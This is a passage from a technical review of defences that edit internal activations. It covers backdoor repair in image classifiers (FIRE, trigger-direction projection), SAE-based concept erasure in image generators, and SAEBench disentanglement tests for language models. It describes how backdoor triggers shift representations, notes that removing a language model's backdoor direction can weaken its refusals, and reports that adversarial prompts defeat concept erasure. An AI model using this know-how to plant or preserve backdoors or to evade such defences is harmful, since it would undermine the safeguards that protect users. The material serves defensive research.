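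| WaNet (a slight warp) | 91.2 | 95.8 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |

Every attack has at least one layer where a single subtraction restores most labels. In 10 of the 21 models, the best layer came within one percentage point of clean accuracy (Ahlers and colleagues write "over half"). The largest gap was 13.4 points, for InputAware on traffic signs. They don't report attack success after repair, but these figures put an upper limit on it. If 91.7 per cent of BadNets images regain their true label, at most 8.3 per cent can still go to the target class.

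The repair can fail if it is applied at too early or too late a layer. WaNet bends each picture slightly, which changes different pixels in different pictures, so there is no common shift to subtract at the first layer. For the late case, suppose two classes sit at −2 and 2 on a line and, by the last block, the trigger sends every image to 5. The shifts are then 7 and 3, with an average of 5, and subtracting 5 puts both classes at 0. No choice of direction can recover the true class at that point. FIRE also suggests repairing at the earliest depth where the trigger has become a stable shift, before later layers discard the picture's content.

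### Updating the correction as inputs arrive

In use, FIRE doesn't know the trigger or the best layer. It keeps running averages of the flagged images and their altered copies at each layer, and every new flagged image updates them:

new mean = old mean + (new activations − old mean) / n

where n is the number of images counted so far at that layer. FIRE then recomputes b, subtracts it at the first layer and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, FIRE repeats the procedure at the next layer. It accepts the first label that differs from the original, or keeps the original if no layer changes it.

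The first few corrections are crude. With only one flagged image, the formula for b places the corrected activations halfway between those of the average clean image and those of the altered copy of the flagged one. This correction removes half of what distinguishes the flagged image from the average, along with the trigger. As more flagged images arrive, their individual contents average out and b gets closer to the trigger's own shift.

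The team compared FIRE with ZIP, which cleans the picture with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) before classification, and with ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and pads the border. The table again gives the percentage of triggered images given the correct label, for the same network and dataset.

| Attack | FIRE, 1st image | FIRE, 10th image | ZIP | ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
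| BadNets | 22.6 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 67.4 |
| Blended | 25.4 | 64.0 | 45.0 | 33.8 |
| Blind | 3.8 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 26.9 |
| Bpp | 29.4 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| FTrojan | 29.4 | 67.7 | 61.0 | 78.9 |
| InputAware | 24.6 | 72.1 | 40.2 | 62.4 |
| WaNet | 17.6 | 71.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |

By the tenth image, FIRE beat ZIP on all 21 models and ShrinkPad on 19. On the first image, it beat ZIP on only 9 and ShrinkPad on 4. The first-image result is the relevant one for a car that meets a single doctored sign. More images did not always help either. Accuracy on traffic signs under InputAware fell from 71 per cent on the first image to 62 per cent on the tenth. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.4 seconds or more for ZIP and 3 to 5 milliseconds for ShrinkPad.

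Even on the tenth image, FIRE remains well below what the best layer achieved with a known trigger. Ten images give a noisier estimate than 100 matched pairs, and the stopping rule probably lowers accuracy too, because it accepts any new label, including a wrong one. The rule also gives the deeper layers less data, since they update their averages only when the earlier layers have failed to change the label. This should affect InputAware most, because it needs a correction at the last block.

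Clean images that the detector passes never reach FIRE, so their accuracy stays the same. To test the effect of clean images flagged by mistake, Ahlers and colleagues mixed 20 per cent clean images into the flagged images. Accuracy on triggered images fell by 4.3 points on average and by 12.4 for WaNet. They don't report accuracy on the wrongly flagged clean images, but FIRE searches layer after layer for an edit that changes the label, and any change to a correct label is an error.

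### Overlap with the class directions

How much an edit harms such images depends on the overlap between the trigger's direction and the directions that carry class information. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is negative for one class and positive for the other, and a clean image of the negative class is at (−2, 0). The trigger moves every image 5 units along v = (0.6, 0.8), which adds (3, 4). The overlap ρ is the cosine of the angle between v and the class direction (1, 0), which is 0.6 here.

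The triggered image lands at (1, 4), on the positive side. Subtracting (3, 4) returns it to exactly (−2, 0), so the edit causes no other change, however large the overlap. The edit does damage when the shift doesn't match the image. A clean image at (2, 0), flagged by mistake, moves to (−1, −4) and changes class. If the trigger moved some image by only 4 units, the same subtraction would overshoot by 1 unit along v and leave the class coordinate off by 0.6.

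Projection is an alternative that doesn't need to know how far the trigger moved each image, because it removes everything along v:

corrected x = x − (x · v) × v

For the triggered image, x · v = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8, and the result is (−1.28, 0.96). A clean image at (−2, 0) ends at the same point. The projection removes the trigger completely, but it also removes 36 per cent of the class signal, because it keeps only a share 1 − ρ² of that signal. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) derives this factor for any two features that share a latent space. It also shows that a slanted projection can remove v and preserve the class direction exactly, as long as the two don't lie on the same line. In the example, this projection replaces the first coordinate with (first − 0.75 × second) and sets the second to zero, which takes (1, 4) back to (−2, 0). However, it amplifies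 some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), so noise in the second coordinate adds noise to the class signal.

| Overlap ρ | Triggered image at −2, after subtraction | Clean image at 2, after subtraction | Image at −2, after projection | Least possible amplification by a slanted projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.82 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | −2 | −1 | −1.28 | 1.25 |
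| 0.9 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.38 | 2.29 |

The middle three columns give the class coordinate. A backdoor can work even if the overlap at one layer is 0, because later layers can still turn the separate trigger signal into evidence for the target class.

Slanted projections can also erase a concept while changing the data less than ordinary ones do. *LEACE* (2023), a method for erasing a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it, gives a two-coordinate example in which both projections erase the concept fully, but the average squared change is 1 for the slanted projection and 2 for the ordinary one. However, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier findings that concept-erasure methods also remove information the task needs.

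Samanta and colleagues measured the damage in the extreme case, where two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. In 30 small autoencoders that compressed 16 features into four codes, removing B's direction raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that removing a backdoor direction from a language model also weakened its refusal of harmful requests, unless the edit spared the directions that the backdoor and refusal shared.

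Ahlers and colleagues report no cosines between trigger and class directions, but they tested projection in FIRE. It improved accuracy for BadNets, Blended and FTrojan and could reduce it for InputAware and WaNet. The first three are the attacks that FIRE repairs well in the earliest layers, before the network has computed the class. The other two need correction in deeper layers, where trigger and class directions are more likely to overlap. This overlap could explain the difference in accuracy, but the deeper shifts may also vary more from image to image.

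### The cost in clean accuracy

A projection applied to the whole model puts a number on collateral change, because it affects every input. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, estimated the trigger's direction from matched pairs, as FIRE does when the trigger is known. They then removed it from every weight matrix that writes to the network's main stream of activations:

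new W = W − r × rᵀ × W

where r is the direction at unit length. The network can then no longer write anything along r. Over 33 backdoored models, average attack success fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0. The main failure was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. In these models the trigger's direction evidently carried little that the classifier needed for normal images.

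The edit restored the true label for 64.7 per cent of triggered images, well below clean accuracy. The team attributes at least part of the gap to the trigger covering or distorting the image. They also reversed the edit by adding the shift to clean images at one layer, which caused 93.7 per cent of them to be classified as the target class. This is good evidence that the direction causes the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. They don't offer the method as a defence because it requires the trigger.

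### Reconstructing the shift from clean images

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the shift without a single triggered image. They work at the last layer before classification, where each class k has a weight vector w_k and the class with the highest score wins. For every class, they look for the shortest vector s_k that would send all the clean images there. Leaving out the constant terms in the scores, the condition is

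(w_k − w_j) · (x + s_k) ≥ 0 for every clean image x and every other class j

A trigger has to do much the same thing with a change too small to notice, so training on it pulls the target class's boundary towards the clean images. The vector for the target class should therefore be unusually short. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, it was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes, while the next shortest was only 0.44 standard deviations below the average. The target's vector also closely resembled the shift that the real trigger caused.

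The condition shows that overlap is unavoidable at this layer. To win against class j, the vector must have a component along w_k − w_j, which is exactly the direction that separates the two classes. Projecting it out would damage normal classification. Instead, the team retrains the model to give correct labels both with and without the shift:

loss = classification loss for x + β × classification loss for (x + s)

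where s is the vector for the suspected target class and both terms use the true labels. The averages below cover six attacks on an 18-layer network, with 5 per cent of the training data available for the repair.

| Dataset | Attack success, before / after (%) | Clean accuracy, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7 / 2.4 | 93.7 / 92.2 |
| GTSRB | 99.0 / 2.4 | 94.2 / 93.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.8 / 0.4 | 62.2 / 58.9 |

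Iwahana and colleagues compared FIRE with eight other defences and describe it as consistently superior, but their averages don't quite support this. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning method FT-SAM left attack success at 2.0 per cent and clean accuracy at 92.9 per cent, both slightly better than FIRE's results. On traffic signs, SAU reduced attack success to 0.1 per cent but lost about one point more accuracy than FIRE. FIRE had the best combined score on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer network.

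One of their checks suggests the exact direction matters less than the title implies. When they retrained with the vector of a randomly chosen class at each step, average attack success on TinyImageNet still fell to 3.9 per cent, though clean accuracy was five points lower than with the right vector. They suggest this works because the random choice sometimes picks the target class. But with 200 classes that happens only once in 200 steps on average, so some of the benefit probably comes from making the classifier resistant to shifts in general.

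### Separable triggers in mixed codes

FIRE is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that disentanglement determines whether an edit can work. Its classifiers were trained only to predict labels, some of them false, and the repair doesn't require any individual code to have its own meaning. Rotating the codes and undoing the rotation in the next layer would not change any corrected label, just as it doesn't change an autoencoder's resistance to attack.

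FIRE does need a layer where the trigger produces a consistent shift and the true class remains recoverable. One could call this disentanglement of a single factor, but none of the standard scores measures it. A more useful test would check how much the shift varies between images and how much it overlaps with the class directions. An adaptive attacker may be able to prevent the trigger shift from being separable from the class information, so finding this separation in today's backdoored models does not guarantee it in future ones.

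Iwahana and colleagues also tried editing individual codes by pruning the neurons that their reconstructed shift changed most, which amounts to setting those codes to zero. On CIFAR-10, this left average attack success at 46 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent after retraining against the whole shift. Pruning also gave lower clean accuracy. The Trojan attack still succeeded 70 per cent of the time after pruning, while InputAware, which they call IAB, fell to 0.3 per cent. So the trigger sometimes sits in a few codes that a defender can switch off, and sometimes spreads over many, as in feature splitting. Retraining also adjusts the rest of the network, so these results don't isolate the difference between editing codes and editing directions. When the team fine-tuned the pruned models on clean images, the success rate of the BadNets attack rose from 38 per cent to 100 per cent.

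## Removing concepts from image generators: SAeUron and SAEmnesia compared

FIRE doesn't need codes with meanings of their own, but its approach is harder to apply when removing a concept such as nudity or an artist's style from an image generator, because the generator must still draw thousands of other things. Several teams have therefore looked for codes that each stand for a single concept. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains an SAE without labels and edits the codes that respond most to the unwanted concept. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) adds labels so that training ties each concept to one code. Both methods edit the same generator and use the same benchmark, so comparing them is the nearest thing to a controlled test of concentrating a concept in one code against splitting it across several.

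SAeUron and SAEmnesia both work on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of 50 or 100 steps, guided by the prompt. The UnlearnCanvas benchmark supplies a version further trained on 20 objects in 50 artistic styles. Both methods attach an SAE to the part of the network that most affects objects. At each step, this part outputs a 16 by 16 grid of activation vectors, one for each patch of the picture. The SAE converts each vector into 20,480 codes, of which about 32 are active.

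### Finding the codes for a concept

Cywiński and Deja rank codes with a concept score, which they compute separately for every denoising step:

score(i, c) = mean(i, with c) / sum over codes j of mean(j, with c) − mean(i, without c) / sum over codes j of mean(j, without c)

Here mean(i, with c) is the average activity of code i on images that contain concept c. Suppose a code averages 0.6 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on other pictures, and the averages of all the codes add up to 20 in both cases. Its score for cats is 0.6/20 − 0.1/20 = 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025. A code that is equally active on both kinds of picture scores 0.

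SAeUron edits every code above a threshold, which the researchers tune for each object. The top codes for dogs respond to parts such as ears and paws, which is a clear case of feature splitting. The splitting is milder than the contrast between the two methods suggests, since SAeUron edits an average of only 1.9 codes per object at each step, and one code per style.

### Tying each concept to one code

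SAEmnesia starts from an SAE trained without labels and assigns each of the 70 objects and styles to its highest-scoring code. The labels come from the prompts that produced the training images. Further training then minimises

loss = reconstruction loss + β × (assignment + η × decorrelation) + λ × sparsity

The assignment term pushes a concept's code to be active whenever the concept is present:

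assignment = average over the concepts c in the sample of −log σ(v_c)

where v_c is the value of the assigned code before the SAE discards all but the 32 largest, and σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). A value of 0 costs 0.69, and a value of 3 costs only 0.05. The decorrelation term is the average correlation between object codes and style codes:

decorrelation = average over object codes i and style codes j of ρ(i, j)

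where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of samples. The sparsity term is the sum of the codes' absolute values, which discourages other codes from carrying the concept too.

These terms don't fully enforce a one-to-one match. The assignment term applies only to concepts that are present, so it doesn't penalise the cat code for responding to dogs. The decorrelation term doesn't either, because cats and dogs are both objects. The sparsity term discourages unnecessary activity, whichever concept causes it.

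For the concept "Flowers", the training raised the highest score of any code from 0.017 to 0.040, and the other codes scored far lower. Concentration clearly improved, but the code's share of total activity is only about four percentage points higher on pictures of flowers than on others. Cassano and colleagues also found that the top-scoring code for each object identified that object almost as well as all the codes together. Like MIG and DCI, these results measure how well a concept can be read from the codes, not how well it can be edited.

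The final version uses a supervision strength of β = 3. With β = 10, the edited generator produced only white images.

### Pushing a code below zero

Both methods change a selected code by the same rule:

new value = γ × mean(i, with c) × old value, if the old value is above the code's overall average

The multiplier γ is negative, so the edit reverses the code's sign. With γ = −5, a mean of 0.5 and an old value of 0.8, the new value is −2. This edit subtracts 2.8 times the code's decoder vector from the activations, whereas setting the code to zero would subtract 0.8 times the vector. The condition protects patches where the code is barely active.

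Such an edit goes far beyond undoing the code's contribution. SAEmnesia's encoder never produces negative values, so its decoder was never trained on them. Even with a pure code, the rest of the generator may still receive activations unlike any it has received before.

### Results on UnlearnCanvas

Classifiers label the generated pictures to score each edit. The removal score is the share of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognises the removed object. Two retention scores give the classification accuracy on the other objects and on the styles. The table includes SalUn, which changes the generator's weights instead of editing latent codes.

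| Method | Object removed (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Styles kept (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| SAeUron, rerun by the SAEmnesia team | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| SAeUron, as first published | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |

SAEmnesia does better than the rerun on every measure. Its image quality is also slightly better, with an FID of 111 for object removal against SAeUron's 124. FID compares the statistics of generated and reference images, and a lower score is better.

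SAEmnesia also takes fewer trials to tune. For each concept, Cassano and colleagues count 210 trials for SAeUron, from 7 possible multipliers and 30 possible selections of codes. SAEmnesia needs only the 7 trials for the multipliers. Some of the work saved in tuning is instead done in training, where each step takes about five times as long and requires labels.

SAEmnesia's advantage grew when the team removed nine objects one after another. SAEmnesia removed them in 92.4 per cent of cases and SAeUron in 64 per cent. But average retention fell to 60.9 per cent for SAEmnesia and 48.4 per cent for SAeUron, so both badly damaged content they were supposed to spare. Styles are much easier to remove. Cywiński and Deja removed 49 of the 50 styles at once with their unlabelled SAE, and retention stayed at 95 per cent or more.

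SalUn has the highest average for objects, mainly because it preserves other content better. SAEmnesia leads when the average includes styles, at 94.85 per cent against 92.43. SAEmnesia is also easier to undo, since detaching the SAE restores the original generator. But a defender can evidently remove objects without disentangled codes and with little change to other content.

### The choice of baseline

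The two SAeUron rows in the table differ by more than random variation could plausibly explain. Cassano and colleagues reran SAeUron with the public code and trained SAEs, but the multipliers they list average about −21, whereas those listed by Cywiński and Deja average about −12. A stronger edit should remove more of the object and disturb more of everything else, and the rerun did both, compared with the published result. The difference in multipliers therefore probably explains much of the gap between the rows.

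SAEmnesia's lead in the average shrinks from 9.2 points to 1.6 when it is compared with SAeUron's published result. SAEmnesia removes objects far more often, but its retention is 4 points lower for other objects and 7 points lower for styles. Under the strong claim about disentanglement, the same target effect should come with less collateral change. Here the target effect and the collateral change both increased, and without a comparison at equal removal rates we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the codes and how much from the strength of the edit.

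Cassano and colleagues provide part of that comparison by applying one multiplier to all objects and varying it. SAEmnesia scored higher than SAeUron on all three measures over the whole range, and its scores varied less. This is better evidence for SAEmnesia than the headline average, but the methods were still not compared at equal strength, because the rule multiplies γ by the code's average activity, which the extra training increases. For the same reason, SAEmnesia's smaller multipliers, about −6.6 on average, do not necessarily mean smaller edits.

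On another generator, SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia removed far more objects than an unlabelled SAE (63.6 per cent against 13.9) but kept far fewer of the others (45.2 per cent against 85.6). These figures are rough because the classifiers were trained on pictures from the older generator.

### Labels or disentanglement?

SAEmnesia differs from SAeUron in the concentration of its codes, but it also received the name of every object and style, and its SAE trained for longer. The gain could come from any of these differences. SAEmnesia's appendix separates some of them by testing other versions of the training. The last column of the next table counts the denoising steps at which the same code was the most active for both cats and dogs.

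| Training after the unlabelled stage | Average on objects (%) | Steps with a shared cat–dog code |
|---|---|---|
| None (SAeUron, rerun) | 82.29 | 10 |
| Object labels, all codes competing for the label | 79.9 | 0 |
| Object labels, assignment term | 85.59 | 3 |
| Object and style labels, assignment term | 89.82 | 14 |
| The same plus decorrelation (SAEmnesia) | 91.51 | 10 |
| Object and style labels, assignment after the 32-code cut | 85.52 | 0 |

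Style labels raised the average by 4.2 points, and decorrelation raised it by a further 1.7. Most of the improvement therefore came before the addition of decorrelation, the only term meant to separate groups of concepts. The 1.7 figure may be slightly too high, because the component scores in the appendix for the full version average 91.2. The style labels helped mainly by preserving styles, perhaps because each style then had its own code and the object codes carried less style information.

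The cat–dog column shows no sign that better separation produces better edits, though it covers only one pair of concepts. The two versions with no shared code have two of the three worst averages, and SAEmnesia shares a code at as many steps as SAeUron. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar objects still interfere with one another, and suggest penalising correlation between similar concepts more heavily.

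None of these versions isolates the effect of disentanglement. A researcher could test it by training an SAE with the same labels but assigning each concept to several codes, such as five, and editing all of them. If this SAE removed objects as cleanly as SAEmnesia, the labels would explain SAEmnesia's performance. A worse result would suggest that concentrating each concept in one code itself improves removal.

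An unlabelled SAE already gives each style one usable code, and supervision raised the average for styles only from 98.10 to 98.19 per cent. This fits the view that labels help by concentrating a concept that would otherwise be split. But scores so close to 100 per cent left hardly any room for labels to help in another way.

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adapted another supervised method to the same generator, with a less favourable result. Their guided SAE (G-SAE), which also links codes to labelled concepts, removed 78.1 per cent of objects and kept 96.1 per cent of the others and 95.6 per cent of styles. These figures nearly match SAeUron's published ones, although SAeUron uses no labels. The two methods apply different edits, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that labelled codes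 don't automatically give better removal.

### Concepts outside the training labels

A defence will eventually have to remove something that nobody labelled. To test this, Cassano and colleagues trained SAEmnesia on half the styles and tried to remove the other half, using the concept score to find the codes. SAEmnesia removed 53.1 per cent of the unseen styles and SAeUron removed 50.7 per cent, with overall averages of 73.8 and 72.3. In Cywiński and Deja's version of the experiment, SAeUron removed 99.8 per cent of the styles that its SAE had trained on. Both methods therefore often fail on unseen styles, and labelling other styles barely reduces the failures.

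Nudity is closer to what a safety team would want to remove, and SAEmnesia's single-code edit removed it less well than SAeUron did. A detector found 743 exposed body parts in the unedited generator's output for 4,703 test prompts. SAeUron reduced the count to 18, and SAEmnesia reduced it to 47. When Cassano and colleagues edited SAEmnesia's two highest-scoring codes instead of one, the count fell to 9. They attribute the weaker single-code result to the training data, in which only two prompts named nudity. SAeUron edited 205 codes, so supervision still concentrated the concept in far fewer codes. But the two-code edit also used a multiplier of −600, compared with −49 for the single code, so the second code may not account for all of the improvement.

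The number of concepts is another limit. SAEmnesia assigns 70, while a general-purpose generator can draw many thousands. The team expects that keeping assignments stable and separate could become hard at around 20,000 concepts.

### Removed objects and ruined pictures

The removal score is seriously flawed for this comparison because it can count a ruined picture as a successful removal. If an edit turns the cat into a grey smear, the classifier no longer recognises a cat. In their follow-up, Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model to look for such damage. It found visible artifacts in 57.0 per cent of SAeUron's pictures and 49.8 per cent of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2 per cent without an edit. These automatic figures are probably too low, because on a subset of 150 images, a majority of human raters saw artifacts in 90.7 per cent of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the vision-language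 model flagged only 39.5 per cent.

The edits themselves are a likely cause. At the median multiplier, about 28 per cent of activation values fell outside their normal distribution under both methods, so concentrating a concept in one code did not make the edited activations more normal by this measure.

The follow-up's remedy uses the codes only for detection. If a concept's code is more active than average at some patch, the method marks that patch and its immediate neighbours. It then replaces the activation vector of each marked patch with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same picture:

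edited patch = activations of a random patch without the concept

The replacement is always something the generator has just computed, so the method needs no tuned multiplier. The next table shows the effect of replacing the patches that each SAE detects.

| SAE | Edit | Object removed (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Styles kept (%) | Artifacts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Negative multiplier | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 57.0 |
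| SAeUron | Patch replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | Negative multiplier | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia | Patch replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | Negative multiplier | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE | Patch replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 22.5 |

Patch replacement made artifacts much rarer with every SAE, and human raters preferred it to SAEmnesia's original edit in 885 of the 927 judgements that were not ties. With G-SAE, the average of removal and retention rose to 95.3 per cent, above SalUn's. When neighbours were not marked, removal with SAeUron's codes fell to 49 per cent, so much of the concept must sit in patches where those codes are not especially active.

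These results compare the codes more fairly than the original comparison did, because the strength of the edit no longer differs. SAEmnesia's codes still do better than SAeUron's on all three scores, by 6 to 11 points. Supervised codes therefore seem to locate an object more precisely, although the comparison still depends on how the team selected SAeUron's codes, and the labels remain a confounding factor. Changing the edit affected artifacts far more than changing the codes did. Well-separated codes can therefore help a defender find a concept, but using the same codes to remove it can still do harm.

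### Removal under attack

An attack on the prompts reduced SAEmnesia's removal score from 97.60 to 57.50 per cent and SAeUron's from 83.70 to 34.20. SAEmnesia lost fewer points and kept the higher score, but after the attack the classifier recognised the supposedly removed object in more than four in ten of its pictures. A different attack lowered SAEmnesia's score only from 97.5 to 97.0 and SAeUron's from 82.0 to 79.5, so a good result against one attack is weak evidence that a method will resist another.

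Cywiński and Deja argue that such tests overstate the damage. When the object is gone and nothing has replaced it, the classifier's output is close to random and will sometimes match the removed object by chance. For SAeUron, a separate measure of how well a picture matches the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after a successful attack, which suggests that the object rarely returned in full. The same problem makes the scores before the attack harder to interpret, since they also come from running a classifier on damaged pictures.

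Patch replacement did not make concept removal more robust to the stronger attack. The removal rate was 56.2 per cent with SAEmnesia's codes, about the same as with the original edit, and fell to 28.3 per cent with SAeUron's codes.

### Editing the prompt's representation instead

Other methods apply the SAE earlier, in the text encoder that converts the prompt into vectors. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, accept that concepts share codes and choose which codes to edit accordingly. Nudity and "person", for example, both involve codes for the human body. Their method lists the most active codes for each concept and keeps only those unique to the target:

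codes to edit = codes of the target − codes of any concept to be kept

This avoids much of the collateral change without retraining the SAE, but it doesn't remove any part of the target that lies in shared codes. It also depends on the defender's list of concepts to keep. The method then measures the SAE's reconstruction error on each prompt and edits only prompts whose error is below a set threshold. In a test with 50 celebrities as targets, the error clearly separated them from other celebrities, artistic styles and ordinary captions. Most harmless prompts can therefore skip the edit, which protects them even if the codes are mixed.

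*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) also works in the text encoder and aims to remove one person's identity while preserving similar ones. Like Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure, it adds only the decoded change to the original activations. *PEAK* (2026) uses SAEs to remove unsafe content, objects and styles, and reports that this is effective across several generator designs and strongly robust to adversarial prompts.

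## Scoring disentanglement inside language models

Cassano and colleagues could check their edits against a fixed list of 20 objects and 50 styles, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Text, unlike the dSprites images, doesn't come with its factors labelled, and a model trained on it may represent anything from a speaker's gender to the wording of a software licence. An SAE with 65,000 codes probably has codes for thousands of factors that no dataset labels, and nobody can compute a full MIG or DCI score without those labels.

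Researchers therefore use a few properties with reliable labels as stand-ins, such as the profession of the person in a biography, and test how the codes behave on those. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight such tests in *SAEBench* and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The SAEs came from two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. SAEBench is now the standard suite for comparing SAEs.

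One of the eight tests measures only reconstruction. It replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's copy and checks how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token:

loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with the SAE's copy) / (loss with the layer zeroed − original loss)

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) applies SAEBench to a version of Gemma-2-2B with half the weights in its main matrices removed. For one SAE, the three losses were 12.438, 3.234 and 3.125, so the score is 9.204 / 9.313, or 0.988. A score this high is little evidence of disentanglement because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited codes could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active code per token without explaining anything.

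Two other tests also provide little information about editing general factors. One uses a second language model to describe each code and predict when it will be active, and the other removes hazardous biological knowledge. The remaining five measure something closer to what an editor needs to know.

### Finding a factor in a few codes

Sparse probing tests whether a handful of codes is enough to recognise a labelled property. For the property "this text is in French", it works as follows:

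1. Encode French and other texts with the SAE, and average each code over the tokens of each text.
2. Rank the codes by the difference between their mean on French texts and their mean on the others.
3. Keep the top k codes and train a logistic regression on them alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on new texts.

SAEBench uses 35 such tasks and sets k to 1, 2 or 5. A newer version called sae-probes uses 113 tasks and chooses the strength of the regression's penalty by cross-validation.

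The gap in accuracy between k = 1 and k = 5 roughly indicates feature splitting. On a public SAE with 65,000 codes, accuracy rises from 0.72 with one code to 0.85 with five, so the best single code often misses part of the property. Sparse probing does not show whether the chosen codes also carry other factors, because the regression is trained to recognise only one factor.

The absorption test looks for a particular kind of gap. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can save an active code by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" in place of "pig" and "mammal". The mammal code then fails on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a code for words starting with S that responds to 95 per cent of such words and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. The test uses first letters because their labels are certain, and measures how much of the letter's direction comes from codes other than the main ones:

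absorption = contribution of absorbing codes / (contribution of absorbing codes + contribution of main codes)

Absorption is a security gap in a defence. A defender who suppresses a code for weapons may miss one specific weapon because it has its own code.

### Removing codes and watching a classifier

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) edit the codes by setting selected ones to zero, then measure the effect on simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input.

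SCR begins with a deliberately biased classifier. It sees only male professors and female nurses in training, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The test then finds the n codes that contribute most to predicting gender, sets them to zero, and runs the classifier on a balanced set with all four combinations:

SCR = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

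Suppose the biased classifier is 60 per cent accurate on the balanced set and an unbiased one is 95 per cent accurate. If the edit raises accuracy to 67 per cent, SCR is (67 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.2. An edit that removed all the gender information without affecting the profession information would score about 1.

TPP needs no biased data. It trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, then zeroes the N codes most important for one class and compares the damage:

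TPP = average drop in accuracy for the intended class − average drop for the other classes

TPP subtracts the edit's effect on other classes from its effect on the target class, so a low score can mean that the edit damaged other classes or that it did almost nothing. Gupte and colleagues report the two effects separately. Their "original" SAE comes from the full model, and their "retrained" SAE comes from the reduced model.

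| SAE | Codes removed | Drop for the intended class | Drop for other classes | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Original | 500 | 0.412 | 0.016 | 0.395 |
| Retrained | 500 | 0.423 | 0.070 | 0.353 |

When ten codes are removed, the score is low because the target effect is tiny. When 500 are removed, the two SAEs have nearly the same target effect, but the retrained one causes more than four times as much collateral change. Their TPP scores differ much less, at 0.395 and 0.353. The retrained SAE was also far less sparse, with about 4,700 active codes per token compared with 82.

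Neither SCR nor TPP runs the rest of the language model, so an edit can score well on either test even if it makes the model write nonsense.

### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) runs the model to test whether an edit can make it place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

1. Collect questions about cities and Nobel laureates that the model already answers well.
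2. Encode the last token of "Paris" and the last token of "Tokyo".
3. Train a mask that selects which codes to copy from Tokyo to Paris. Half the training examples reward a changed country, and half reward unchanged answers about other attributes.
4. Decode the edited codes, insert the result into the model, and let it complete new prompts.

The cause score is the success rate for changing the intended attribute, and the isolation score is the success rate for preserving the others. The disentanglement score is their average:

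disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

For a city's country, Gupte and colleagues' original SAE had a cause score of 0.705 and an isolation score of 0.460, for an average of 0.583. Their results for all six attributes are below.

| Attribute changed | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: country | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| City: continent | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| City: language | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
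| Laureate: country of birth | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Laureate: field | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Laureate: gender | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The country and continent edits have almost the same average score. The country edit usually moves a city to another country but disturbs its other attributes more often than not, whereas the continent edit usually fails but disturbs other attributes less. If the model kept answering correctly, an edit that did nothing would have a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, for an average of 0.5, so the country edit's 0.58 is a poor result.

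Isolation scores are probably higher for laureates partly because their attributes are less closely linked in the world, and not only because the codes separate them better. A physicist can be born anywhere, but a city in Japan must also be in Asia. If editing a city's country also changes the continent the model gives, the isolation score falls, even though the new continent follows from the edit. Träuble and colleagues found the same difficulty with correlated factors in images.

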